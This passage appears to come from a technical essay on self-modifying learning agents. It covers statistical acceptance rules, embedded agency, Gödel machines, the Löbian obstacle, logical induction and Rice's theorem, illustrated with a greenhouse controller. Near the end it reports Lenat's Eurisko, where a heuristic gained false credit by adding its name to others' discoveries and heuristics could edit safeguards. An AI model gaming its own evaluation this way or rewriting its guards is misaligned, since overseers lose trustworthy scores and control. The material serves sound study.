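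The $2g$ is needed because the measured error may be too low for the new predictor and too high for the old one, each by up to $g$. With this allowance, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. The agent can reuse the same test examples because the limit $g$ holds for the whole family from the start.

The constant $c$ is unknown, but setting $c = 1$ gives a rough idea of what the rule requires. For a capacity of 20 and 95 per cent confidence, $D + \ln(1/\delta)$ is about 23, so $2g$ is about 0.10 with 10,000 test examples and about 0.30 with 1,000. If the margin is 0.02, a new predictor has to lower the measured error by about 12 percentage points with 10,000 examples, or about 32 with 1,000.

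One night gives one example, so the controller would need 27 years to collect 10,000. With 1,000 examples, the rule would probably reject the exposure variable even if it cut the controller's error from 0.40 to 0.10, because the measured gain of around 0.30 would be too small. The rule is this strict partly because the agent can invent its own candidates. If the designer instead listed a thousand predictors in advance, a standard inequality for a finite list would reduce $2g$ to about 0.15 with the same 1,000 examples.

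The margin also limits the number of changes. If the true error starts at 0.40 and no predictor in the family gets below 0.10, the agent can accept at most $0.30/0.02 = 15$ changes, since each removes at least 0.02. In practice it would accept far fewer. With 10,000 examples, the measured error can fall by at most about 0.40 in total (0.30 plus $2g$), and each change must lower it by at least 0.12, so the agent can accept at most three. The maximum is one with 1,000 examples, and only ten even with 920,000.

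The guarantee compares the final predictor only with the best one in the class where the agent stops, not with the best in the whole permitted family. The agent can therefore get stuck, as the controller did when neither half of the exposure variable helped by itself. The guarantee also no longer holds if the agent can weaken the rule.

### Where the theorem stops applying

Learnability in this sense only means getting close to the best predictor in the family, which may be no better than a guess if the readings carry no information about the cause.

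The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change. Cold nights at the greenhouse come in spells, so ten in a row provide less evidence than ten separate ones. The distribution can also change, because the leak in the flue may get worse and every change the controller makes to the heating alters the data it learns from next. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that such data need other mathematical tools, though they expect a limit on reachable capacity to remain relevant.

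A new sensor falls outside the theorem for another reason. All the predictors in the family take the same inputs, and an ethylene detector adds an input that the old examples lack. The designer could avoid this problem by reserving twenty spare inputs in advance. A yes-or-no rule based on a weighted sum of all 23 readings and a constant has VC dimension 24, compared with 4 for the original three readings, so the agent would need more examples, but a manageable number. For an instrument nobody planned for, the theorem can't be used to estimate what the agent would gain, and the agent has to start collecting examples again.

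When all the assumptions hold, an agent with an unbounded family can still learn, but nobody can state in advance how much data it will need. In the 1970s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed a method called *structural risk minimisation* for this situation. The learner arranges its predictors in a series of growing classes, each with a finite VC dimension, and adds a penalty to each predictor's measured error based on the class it comes from. It then picks the predictor with the lowest total.

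For polynomials, one suitable penalty has the same form as $g$, but divides the permitted probability of failure $\delta$ among the degrees, so that degree $k$ gets $\delta/2^{k+1}$. With $c = 1$, a $\delta$ of 0.05 and 1,000 examples, the penalty is 0.08 for degree 1 and 0.19 for degree 19. The learner therefore prefers a polynomial of degree 19 only if it fits better than one of degree 1 by at least 11 percentage points. With 100,000 examples, an advantage of about one point is enough. The learner moves to richer classes as its evidence grows, and it will get close to the right answer after some finite number of examples, though it will need far more if that answer has degree 3,000 than if it has degree 3.

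Solomonoff induction works in a similar way. The class of all computable predictors has infinite VC dimension, so by the theorem no single number of examples is enough for all of them. Yet for each computable environment the total error is finite, with an upper bound that grows with the length of the environment's program. The two results are compatible because only the first concerns a number of examples fixed in advance. A designer therefore needs a bounded family to promise in advance that a controller will work after 1,000 nights. If the controller only has to work eventually, the family can be unbounded, as long as the controller penalizes complexity.

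Wang, Dorchen and Jin also allow the acceptance rule's capacity limit to rise with the amount of data. They note that this gives a separate guarantee for each amount of data, rather than a single guarantee for a fixed capacity.

Large neural networks raise a more practical doubt about worst-case limits. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017) that standard image classifiers could memorise 50,000 training pictures with random labels, yet the same kinds of network classified most new pictures correctly when trained on the true labels. A limit based on capacity alone would be nearly worthless for such networks. Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept that these networks often do far better than the worst case, because of biases in their training and regularities in real data. They reply that a self-modifying learner may keep accepting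 larger classes on the same finite evidence, and that its favourable biases come with no general guarantee.

That reply is fair as a point about guarantees, but the theorem does not show that an agent will predict badly if it grows past every capacity limit. The agent could still predict well in the only world it ever meets. A designer who relies on this, however, is assuming facts about that world that the agent's score on its own records cannot confirm.

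### What a better computer can change

An agent that cannot get more data cannot reduce the number of examples it needs just by moving to a better computer. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough memory, and the simulated learner produces the same predictor from the same examples, with only the running time differing.

Running time can still determine what an agent finds. Searching all programs of 60 bits takes 36,500 years at a million programs per second and 13 days at a trillion per second. But every ten bits added to the answer multiply the work by about a thousand, so programs of 70 bits would take the faster machine 37 years. A better language reduces this work by shortening the answer, as the exposure variable did for the puzzle about early ripening.

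An agent can also lose the ability to learn some rules by changing its hardware. One example is the class of rules of the form "harmful from the $k$-th hour on", where $k$ can be any whole number. This class has VC dimension 1, so an ordinary computer can learn it from a few examples. A device with a fixed number of memory states, such as 256, can't learn it in general. There are more possible values of $k$ than states, so two sets of examples that require different values can leave the device in the same state. It then makes the same forecasts after both and is wrong in at least one case.

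No amount of computing makes one learning method the best for every problem. Suppose the controller sorts nights into four types, by whether the heater burned for long and whether the vent was open, and has seen only three of them. Its log fits both a world where the fourth type is harmful and one where it is harmless, so any forecast about that type is right in one world and wrong in the other. David Wolpert proved more generally in 1996 that, averaged over all possible worlds, every learner does equally well on cases it hasn't seen. Such results are called *no-free-lunch theorems*.

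How much the no-free-lunch theorems matter depends on whether it makes sense to count all worlds equally. With a hundred types of night, there are $2^{100}$ ways to label them as harmful or harmless, and fewer than one in a billion of these has a description shorter than 70 bits. So in nearly all the worlds being averaged, there is hardly any pattern of harm to learn. A learner that favours short descriptions does better in the few worlds that have them and worse in the rest, and most people would accept that trade-off. Every time a self-modifying agent redesigns its inference, it is therefore betting on the kind of world it lives in. It can base the bet on problems it has already met, but this assumes that later problems will resemble them.

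### Agents smaller than their world

The greenhouse contains far more detail than the controller could store, even with perfect sensors and unlimited time. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call the general idea the *big world hypothesis*. Amii (2023), the Canadian institute where Javed presented it, summarises it as the claim that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best course of action. The agent has to approximate it, and the best approximation this month may be a poor one next month.

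In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) describe the practical problem as one of taking in, keeping and discarding the right information. The exposure variable is worth keeping in the controller's memory while the flue leaks. After the repair, the controller could use that memory for something else, but it would have to discover the variable again if a new leak developed. An agent's small size need not prevent it from learning. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh cite a theorem by Dong and colleagues (2022) that limits how much worse a certain bounded learner does than the best unbounded agent. The limit depends on the learner's size and the complexity of its environment.

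Earlier work usually made the agent small by assumption, for instance by restricting its memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the restriction from the agent's position in the world. An *embedded agent* is part of the world it models and smaller than that world. The paper gives Conway's Game of Life as an example of a suitable world. It is an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it could act as an agent. The rest of the grid is larger than any such patch, so adding capacity never lets the agent contain its world.

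Lewandowski and colleagues then define an objective called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that becomes more complex but stays predictable from the agent's own past. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. The second result depends largely on the objective, which rewards an agent for continuing to find new things to learn. In a greenhouse where nothing changed, a controller whose only goal was a green crop could stop learning and do no worse.

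Their experiments measured interactivity as how much continued learning reduced an agent's prediction error, compared with a copy that had stopped learning. Ordinary deep networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity. Deep linear networks, which can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, sustained more of it as they grew larger. The networks that could represent more functions were worse at continual adaptation, so the range of functions a network can represent is not a good guide to how well it keeps learning.

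An agent that has to keep up with a changing world also has fewer examples to learn from, because old ones go out of date. The controller uses only the last sixty nights. If it applied the acceptance rule to that window, with $c = 1$ and a capacity of just 1, a change would have to lower the measured error by more than 0.5. A controller that already gets three nights in five right could almost never make such a change. A longer window would mix examples from before and after a repair to the flue, which would break the assumption behind the rule. In a greenhouse like this one, the controller has to risk some changes to itself with too little evidence for any guarantee of this kind.

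## Whether an agent can model itself and prove its own changes sound

The statistical guarantee needs data, which the controller collects one night at a time. If the controller could instead prove from its own program that a rewrite would do better, it could adopt the rewrite the same evening. For such a proof, it would need an accurate description of itself, which a program can always have, and a way to work out from that description how it will behave, which isn't always possible.

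### A program that contains its own text

A program that contains a full copy of itself seems impossible at first, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. This line avoids the regress:

> Print the following phrase, then print it again in quotation marks: "Print the following phrase, then print it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole line. The phrase needs to appear only twice, because the reader uses it once as an instruction and once as text to copy.

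The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that something similar works for any program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies his result to AI agents by encoding a whole agent, meaning its trained model and the code that runs it, as a single number $e$. Let $\varphi_e$ be the function that program $e$ computes, and let $f$ be any computable procedure that always finishes and turns one program into another. *Kleene's recursion theorem* states that for every such $f$ there is a program $e$ with

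$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}$$

In words, some program $e$ behaves exactly like its transformed version, $f(e)$. If $f$ turns each program $x$ into a program that prints $x$, then $e$ prints its own text. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the mathematician John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine in the same way, by letting $f$ turn a description into a procedure for building the machine described. For the greenhouse, $f$ could turn $x$ into a program that runs the heater, vent and misting line and can inspect the text of $x$. By the theorem, $e$ is then a controller that can inspect its own text.

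### Why an agent cannot always predict itself

Suppose $P$ is a program that takes an agent's text and its latest readings and predicts whether the agent will open the vent. By Kleene's theorem, we can write a controller that runs $P$ on its own text and then does the opposite of what $P$ predicts. If $P$ never outputs anything, the controller never acts. Since $P$ could be any program, no prediction method that an agent can run on itself works for every agent.

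Someone outside the greenhouse could easily predict this controller by running $P$ on a faster computer and reversing the result, but only as long as the controller doesn't use that forecast. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that if an agent defies predictions, either the prediction is wrong or nobody has told the agent the prediction.

No sensible engineer would build a contrary controller, but an ordinary one can also make its own predictions false. Suppose that when the controller predicts it will run the misting line at noon, it shuts the vent in the morning to save moisture. The air is then damp by noon, so it doesn't mist. When it predicts it won't mist, it leaves the vent open, the air dries out, and it mists.

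Some forecasts can account for their own effects. Suppose the controller can choose how long to mist, and each minute of misting it expects reduces the need by half a minute. If it mists for $30 - p/2$ minutes after forecasting $p$, a forecast of 20 minutes is correct. For yes-or-no choices, the forecast can be a probability. If the controller opens the vent when its forecast of opening is below 50 per cent, shuts it when the forecast is above 50, and tosses a coin at exactly 50, it can correctly forecast 50 per cent. Demski and Garrabrant describe a general version called reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle, and randomise where a definite answer would contradict itself. Agents that use them need unlimited computing power.

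Even without such paradoxes, self-prediction takes time. If the controller's rule is to open the vent at 26 degrees, it can predict what it will do at 27 by reading the rule. For a complicated program, the only way to find out what it will do may be to run it. If a controller tried to simulate its whole decision as one step of making that decision, it would have to simulate the simulation too, and so on, and would never finish.

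### An agent inside its own world

Kleene's theorem assumes as much memory as the program needs, but a real agent has limited memory. Demski and Garrabrant compare a person playing a video game with a robot acting in the world. The player is outside the game, affects it only through the buttons, and may be able to hold the whole game in mind. The robot is an embedded agent, made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings and with no clean boundary between inputs and outputs. The greenhouse controller is also embedded. Its processor slightly warms the thermometer next to it, and the damp air corrodes its contacts.

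A complete, detailed model of such a world doesn't fit inside the agent. If the controller's memory has $n$ bits, it can be in $2^n$ states. The greenhouse contains that memory and at least one other thing that can vary, such as a vent that is open or shut, so it has at least $2^{n+1}$ possible states. At least two of those states must therefore have the same representation in memory. Kleene's theorem is compatible with this limit because a program is usually a small part of an agent. A controller with a million bytes of memory can store a 100,000-byte program and a copy of it, but it can't store an exact picture of whatever the million bytes contain, including the picture itself.

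The agent might still hold a short, exact statement of the laws of its world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it could then be sure of the laws but unsure of nearly all their consequences, which they call *logical uncertainty*. More often, the agent's hypotheses will not include the true world. A learner that weighs hypotheses by their success still eventually predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis, but its probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden causes may be badly wrong. Good forecasts of yellowing therefore would not show that the controller had identified the cause.

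### Wolpert's limits on inference devices

A more powerful kind of computer would not remove every limit on self-knowledge. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) derives limits that hold whatever the laws of physics are, and *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a simpler treatment that shows they require few assumptions.

Let $U$ be the set of all possible histories $u$ of a universe. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on $U$. The first, $X(u)$, is the device's set-up, which includes the question put to it. The second, $Y(u)$, is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer occurs in some history. The device *infers* a quantity $\Gamma$ if for every possible value $\gamma$ there is a set-up $x$ such that, in every history with that set-up,

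$$Y(u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Gamma(u) = \gamma \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This covers observation, prediction, memory and control. For example, the controller infers tomorrow's temperature if, for each number of degrees, it can ask whether the temperature will be that number and always answers correctly.

Wolpert proves that every device has something it can't infer. If a device is asked whether its own answer is no, a correct answer would have to satisfy $Y(u) = -Y(u)$, which is impossible because $Y(u)$ is either 1 (yes) or −1 (no). Wolpert presents this as a refutation of Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea that a vast enough intellect could foresee everything. The theorem still applies if a second device is added to handle the difficult question, because the two together form a larger device.

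Another theorem shows that if two devices can be set up independently, so that any set-up of one can occur with any set-up of the other, at most one can infer the other's answers. Suppose both could. Then the first could correctly answer whether the second answers yes, which requires $Y_1 = Y_2$, and the second could correctly answer whether the first answers no, which requires $Y_2 = -Y_1$. Both set-ups can occur in the same history, so this again gives the contradiction $Y_1 = -Y_1$. The greenhouse's maker might therefore add a monitor that always infers the controller's answers, but the controller could not then infer the monitor's.

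The definition gives a device credit even for answers that are right by accident, which makes the impossibility results stronger. But it also requires the device to be right in every history with the given set-up, so the theorems don't prevent the controller from predicting itself correctly on 999 nights in a thousand. Wolpert also rejects the broader claim that no forecast can account for the effect of learning it. Control theory routinely produces forecasts that do, such as the forecast of 20 minutes of misting. Wolpert's theorems therefore rule out guaranteed knowledge of everything about itself for a self-modifying agent, but they don't rule out a great deal of useful self-knowledge.

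### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a self-improving agent that relies on proof comes from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine has a single life of $T$ time steps, and it tries to maximise the total reward it expects from now until the end:

$$u = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $\mu$ is a probability distribution that describes how the environment behaves. The machine may not know $\mu$, but its designer specifies a set $M$ of possible distributions.

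The designer starts the machine with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, the possible environments, the machine's own initial text, and the formula for utility. They also include the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. Including the initial text is not circular, because of Kleene's theorem.

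While the problem-solver runs the greenhouse, the searcher tries short programs that write proofs. Each line of a proof has to be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or record what some part of the machine's memory currently contains. This last option lets the machine use its sensor readings. But some parts of the memory, such as the pointer to the instruction the processor is carrying out, change as the machine reads them, and it must not treat an old value as current.

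The searcher is looking for a proof that, at some stated time $t_1$, switching to a new program gives higher utility than carrying on:

$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{carry on at } t_1)$$

When the machine finds a proof that justifies a change to its software, it checks that the switch time $t_1$ has not passed, waits until then, and hands control to the new program. The new program can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

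Schmidhuber proves that each such switch is globally optimal, in the sense that the machine could not have proved the inequality if waiting for a better rewrite were the better choice. Carrying on includes continuing to search, so its utility already reflects every better rewrite the searcher might find later. The greenhouse controller rejected each half of the exposure variable because neither helped on its own. A Gödel machine could adopt both in one rewrite, or adopt one because it made the other worth adding.

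The theorem compares switching now with waiting. It doesn't show that the machine will find the best possible program, or that it will ever change at all. If no rewrite can be proved useful, the machine never replaces its initial program. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that a disastrous rewrite is beneficial. But consistency isn't enough for the result to hold in the greenhouse. An axiom stating that damp air yellows leaves is consistent but false, and the machine could use it to prove that less misting would help the crop.

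The designer therefore still influences the machine after it has replaced the designer's code, because it can rewrite its axioms only when it can prove from the current ones that doing so is worthwhile. This creates a dilemma in choosing the set $M$ of environments. If $M$ contains only environments in which leaf colour depends on temperature and humidity, the machine will never prove that an ethylene detector is useful. If $M$ contains every computable environment, any change the machine considers will do harm in some of them, so it can't prove that the change helps in all of them. The designer can weight the environments and require a proof about the average instead, but the result then depends on the weights, as AIXI's behaviour does.

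Finding proofs is also slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their length, with each extra bit halving a program's share. A 30-bit program that needs a thousand steps to write its proof finishes after the searcher has run roughly a trillion steps, or about 18 minutes at a billion steps per second. A 60-bit program would take far too long. The machine could rewrite its searcher to speed it up, but the original searcher would first have to find a proof justifying the change. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine.

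### The Löbian obstacle

The natural first rewrite for such an agent is a successor that reasons in the same way but faster. Oddly, a proof-based agent has great difficulty approving it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call an agent that approves the construction of agents very similar to itself a *tiling* agent, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The difficulty comes from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable" in some formal system $S$ that includes arithmetic. Löb's theorem is

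$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

In words, if $S$ proves that $P$ is true provided it is provable, then $S$ already proves $P$.

Suppose the controller acts only when it can prove in $S$ that the action won't harm the crop, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule with a better search. The controller can prove that the successor will act only after proving in $S$ that the action is harmless. To conclude that the action will be harmless, it also needs to prove that if $S$ proves the action harmless, then it is. By Löb's theorem, $S$ can prove such an implication only if it can prove the action harmless in the first place. The controller would therefore have to prove separately that each of the successor's future actions is harmless, and if it could do that, it would have little need for a better successor.

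Adding the rule "whatever this system proves is true" would make the system inconsistent. The rule would apply to the statement $0 = 1$, so by Löb's theorem the new system would prove it. This obstacle is more serious than the familiar problem that some safe rewrites can't be proved safe, because it affects almost any rewrite that leaves decisions to a later proof-based version.

It may also affect Schmidhuber's suggestion that a Gödel machine could easily prove the value of making part of its proof searcher twice as fast. That proof looks doubtful if the value is supposed to come from finding later rewrites sooner. Finding rewrites sooner helps only if they are good, and the machine can't prove from its own axioms that every rewrite they justify will be good.

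Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to make a bad choice in a single decision. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It searches for a proof of what it would receive in each case, takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If $P$ had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of $P$ would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can prove all this, so it can prove that $P$ is true if provable. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is therefore provable, and with enough time to search, the agent takes the five.

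One remedy is to make the agent sometimes choose at random, in a way it can't foresee, so it learns from experience what the ten-dollar bill is worth. Demski and Garrabrant show that this can still mislead the agent. An applicant for a security guard job might learn that an unpredictable theft goes unpunished, although an employer who can read the applicant's character would never hire someone who steals as a policy.

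### Ways round the obstacle

The controller could approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let $S_1$ be the system $S$ with the added axiom that everything $S$ proves is true, let $S_2$ add the same claim about $S_1$, and so on. A controller that uses $S_{100}$ can approve a successor that uses $S_{99}$, which can approve one that uses $S_{98}$. Each generation can prove less than the one before. With one rewrite a night, the sequence reaches its last level in a little over three months, when the hundredth successor uses $S$ itself.

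To avoid running out, a designer might use an endless sequence of systems, each of which vouches for the next. This can lead to what Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox, where each system's trust in the next is free from contradiction but has no basis. Suppose the controller has to alert the grower to the leaking flue, and any night will do. Tonight's controller accepts that tomorrow's will either send the message or leave it to a later one that will, so it does nothing. Tomorrow's controller reasons the same way, and the message never goes out.

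The old controller could instead stay in place and check a proof for every action its successor proposes. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because once the old controller has checked a proof in $S$, it has itself proved the statement. But it then has to keep checking for as long as the system runs, and its original axioms permanently limit what the successor may do. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't by itself remove the obstacle from Löb's theorem, since a version of the theorem holds for reasoners with limited resources.

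Another approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on his observation to study agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Their agents follow a *policy*, which assigns an action to every possible observation, and some actions change what the policy does elsewhere. For any policy $\pi$ that includes such changes, they define an effective policy $\text{eff}(\pi)$, which has the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on effective behaviour:

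$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi] = \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{eff}(\pi)]$$

An agent that chooses its whole policy at once never gains by choosing one that modifies itself, because a policy that produces the same behavior without self-modification is just as good. The proof is one line long. But such an agent must decide at the start how to respond to everything it might ever observe, which leaves nothing for a more capable later version to work out.

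Demski and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that chooses each action when the time comes, which may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a green or a red button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it does better to press red, though two greens would pay more. To prove that this agent has no reason to modify itself, they have to assume that such coordination failures don't occur. They admit that the proof relies too heavily on this assumption, and they describe their results as sketches. The results also concern agents that stay as they are, whereas the controller has to identify changes that would improve it.

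### Calibrated belief in place of proof

An agent without proofs needs a way to assign probabilities to statements about programs and mathematics. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide one, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant report that if an agent starts with rough probabilities and corrects them whenever a new proof appears, the probabilities can swing wildly without ever settling on reasonable estimates.

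Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a better method in *Logical Induction* (2016). It uses a model of a market in mathematical statements, where a contract pays one dollar if its statement is true. The agent sets the prices, which serve as its probabilities, and each day a theorem prover settles more statements. The traders are programs that must compute their trades reasonably quickly. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this condition.

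Under this requirement, the agent learns to expect any quickly recognisable pattern among true statements, often well before proofs of the individual cases appear, because a trader could profit by betting on the pattern until the prices reflected it. The requirement also makes the probabilities calibrated in the long run, roughly in the sense that about nine in ten of the statements priced at 90 cents turn out true. The method can also handle self-reference. The price of a statement like "the price of this statement will be below 50 cents" settles at around 50 cents, much like the contrary controller's 50 per cent forecast.

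A logical inductor also comes to treat its future probabilities as reliable. If it expects its later probability for a statement to be high, it tends to assign that statement a high probability now. This gives an agent grounds for relying on a later version of itself without proving that its own proof system is sound, which partly addresses the Löbian obstacle.

The answer is only partial because the guarantees hold in the long run, with no useful deadline for any particular question, and the algorithm is far too slow to be practical. The method also assigns probabilities to statements without choosing actions, so it doesn't settle what an agent should do when it can predict its own choice. Errors can also accumulate over many rewrites, which doesn't happen with sound proofs, however many the agent relies on. If the controller is 99 per cent confident in each rewrite it approves, its confidence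 is accurate, and errors are independent, the chance that a hundred rewrites in a row are all sound is about 37 per cent.

### What a checker can decide

Whether it uses proof or probability, an agent would benefit from a program that could determine whether a proposed rewrite kept some desirable behaviour. *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no program can do this for every rewrite. The theorem applies to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack.

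Suppose the property is that the controller never runs the heater when the thermometer reads above 30 degrees, and suppose that a checker could always decide whether a program has it. Let $f$ replace each program that passes the check with one that always runs the heater, and each program that fails with one that never runs it. By Kleene's theorem, some program $e$ behaves like $f(e)$. If $e$ passes, it always runs the heater, so it should have failed. If $e$ fails, it never runs the heater, so it should have passed. Both cases contradict the assumption that the checker is always right, so no such checker exists.

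The program $e$ is another version of the contrary controller, but it contradicts a check's verdict instead of a forecast. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) uses the same construction to argue that some program can exploit any fully published audit rule. The construction shows that such a program exists, but not that a self-modifying agent is likely to come across it.

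Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns unlimited sets of inputs, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. This reply works well for small programs. If the thermometer has 60 possible values and the other two sensors have 101 each, there are 612,060 possible sets of readings. When a program uses only the latest set, and a timer stops it after a millisecond, the controller can test every case in about ten minutes. But a program that uses one set of readings from each of the past sixty days has about $10^{347}$ possible cases, too many to test.

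An agent can instead make only the rewrites it can verify. Rice's theorem allows a checker that approves some programs, rejects others, and reports "unknown" for the rest, and the agent can refuse any rewrite the checker hasn't approved. A designer can also add a fixed guard that turns the heater off above 30 degrees, whatever the program does. As long as the guard works, this limit holds after every rewrite, and nobody has to inspect the program. But the controller must never rewrite the guard, even if the grower needs the house at 40 degrees to kill pests.

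These restrictions leave out some good programs. For example, the agent could restrict its rewrites to a language whose programs always finish, which makes them easier to analyse. But every such language leaves out some programs that would have finished, for the same reason that the program $D$ defeats any attempt to list every program that always finishes. A stricter checker gives more reliable approvals but reports "unknown" more often, especially for unfamiliar designs.

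For the ethylene problem, the agent's axioms impose a tighter limit. A proof that the nightly refit will produce the same weights in half the time needs only facts about the program and the hardware. The controller might also be able to prove that connecting a new detector does no harm, as long as its program ignores the readings. Schmidhuber describes a relaxed Gödel machine that accepts any change it can prove is no worse, and such a machine could make the connection. But a rule that opens the vent when the detector's reading is high would be useful only if the reading was related to the crop, and the controller can't prove that from its old axioms. It would have to test the rule on the plants, as self-improving systems do when they replace proof with tests.

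## Testing self-made changes, and changing the tests

A test on the plants can show that a change helps even when no axiom explains why. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give a similar reason for abandoning proof in agents that write software. How much a tool for running tests helps such an agent depends on the agent's language model and on the job, and a tool made for one set-up can confuse an agent in another. Nobody knows how to derive the effect from the program text, so the practical course is to add the tool and measure what happens.

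An agent that improves itself by testing its changes can't change the test as freely as it changes everything else, because two scores are comparable only if they come from the same test. It also improves only in ways that the test measures.

### What a fixed test cannot register

The value of a new concept may appear only in tasks that the current evaluator can't express. Cao and Yang call the resulting difficulty the *verifier gap*, where "verifier" is their word for an evaluator.

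Suppose the controller has acquired a variable for ethylene. It first uses the variable to save the leaves, and the green share shows the benefit within a fortnight. Growers also use ethylene to ripen tomatoes picked green, so the controller could learn to ripen the last fruit of the season before the frost. But its evaluator has no term for ripeness, and ripe tomatoes are red, so the green share would fall and the evaluator would reject the new rule.

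Cao and Yang distinguish this from slow feedback. People who test a drug know what success would look like, but may wait years to observe it. The controller's two-week wait is a mild case, and ten identical greenhouses would allow ten times as many trials. More greenhouses wouldn't help with the ripening rule, because each would show a lower green share. Cao and Yang add that concepts such as entropy and the gene proved their worth through the theories and technologies that followed, not by raising a score that scientists already used.

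The distinction is less sharp than Cao and Yang suggest, because it depends on how broadly the designer defines the evaluator. If the controller's evaluator were the grower's yearly income, the ripening rule would count in the controller's favour, and the problem would be slow feedback rather than a missing standard. However, a designer can't easily make an evaluator both broad and fast. Income also depends on the weather and the price of tomatoes, and the controller would get one noisy figure a year instead of 26 cleaner ones.

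Cao and Yang suggest keeping some apparently useless concepts until a use for them appears, as happens in science when many researchers follow their curiosity. An agent with limited memory would still need a rule for choosing which ones to keep.

### Heuristics that revised heuristics

Douglas Lenat faced this problem in the 1970s with AM, a program that explored mathematics without being given a theorem to prove. It started with about a hundred concepts, mostly from set theory, and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, describes how some heuristics suggested topics, experiments and definitions, while others rated the results for usefulness and "interestingness". AM used these ratings in place of a correct answer. It arrived at whole numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, then stopped producing good ideas.

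Lenat and Brown trace AM's success to the way it stored concepts. Each concept was a short Lisp program, and AM made new concepts by making small changes to old programs. For example, one definition says that two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first elements match and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. Removing the condition on first elements leaves a definition of two lists having the same length, which is close to the concept of number. Lisp and elementary mathematics have similar building blocks, so small changes to a useful definition often produced another useful one.

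On their account, AM stalled because it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Its original heuristics worked better for sets than for numbers. Lenat first tried treating heuristics as one more field for the program to explore. But a heuristic in Lisp was a long program without such a close relation to the language, and small changes to it nearly always produced something useless. The idea of self-modification was the same in both cases, but whether it worked depended on the language.

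For his next program, Eurisko, Lenat therefore designed a language in which each heuristic consisted of many small, meaningful parts. A rule such as "if something helps only occasionally, try a more specialised version" could then apply to a mathematical operation, another heuristic or itself. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery.

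In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat reports that one new heuristic in the Eurisko program quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. It watched for valuable discoveries by other heuristics and added its own name to the list of discoverers. Another heuristic recommended deleting all heuristics that the program had made, but by luck Eurisko deleted that heuristic early. The false credit was harder to prevent because the heuristics could edit any of the code, including a safeguard. Lenat finally protected a small part of the program from changes by the rest.

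Eurisko's best-known success came in 1981, when it designed the fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. The journalist George Johnson notes that it had some help from Lenat, who claimed about 60 per cent of the credit. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, repeat Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that Eurisko's user served as its evaluator by interpreting the output and removing unproductive heuristics. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, remarks that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed AM. The two programs show that rules can usefully revise rules, but they do not show that Eurisko could tell good revisions from bad ones without Lenat.

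### Agents that test new versions of themselves

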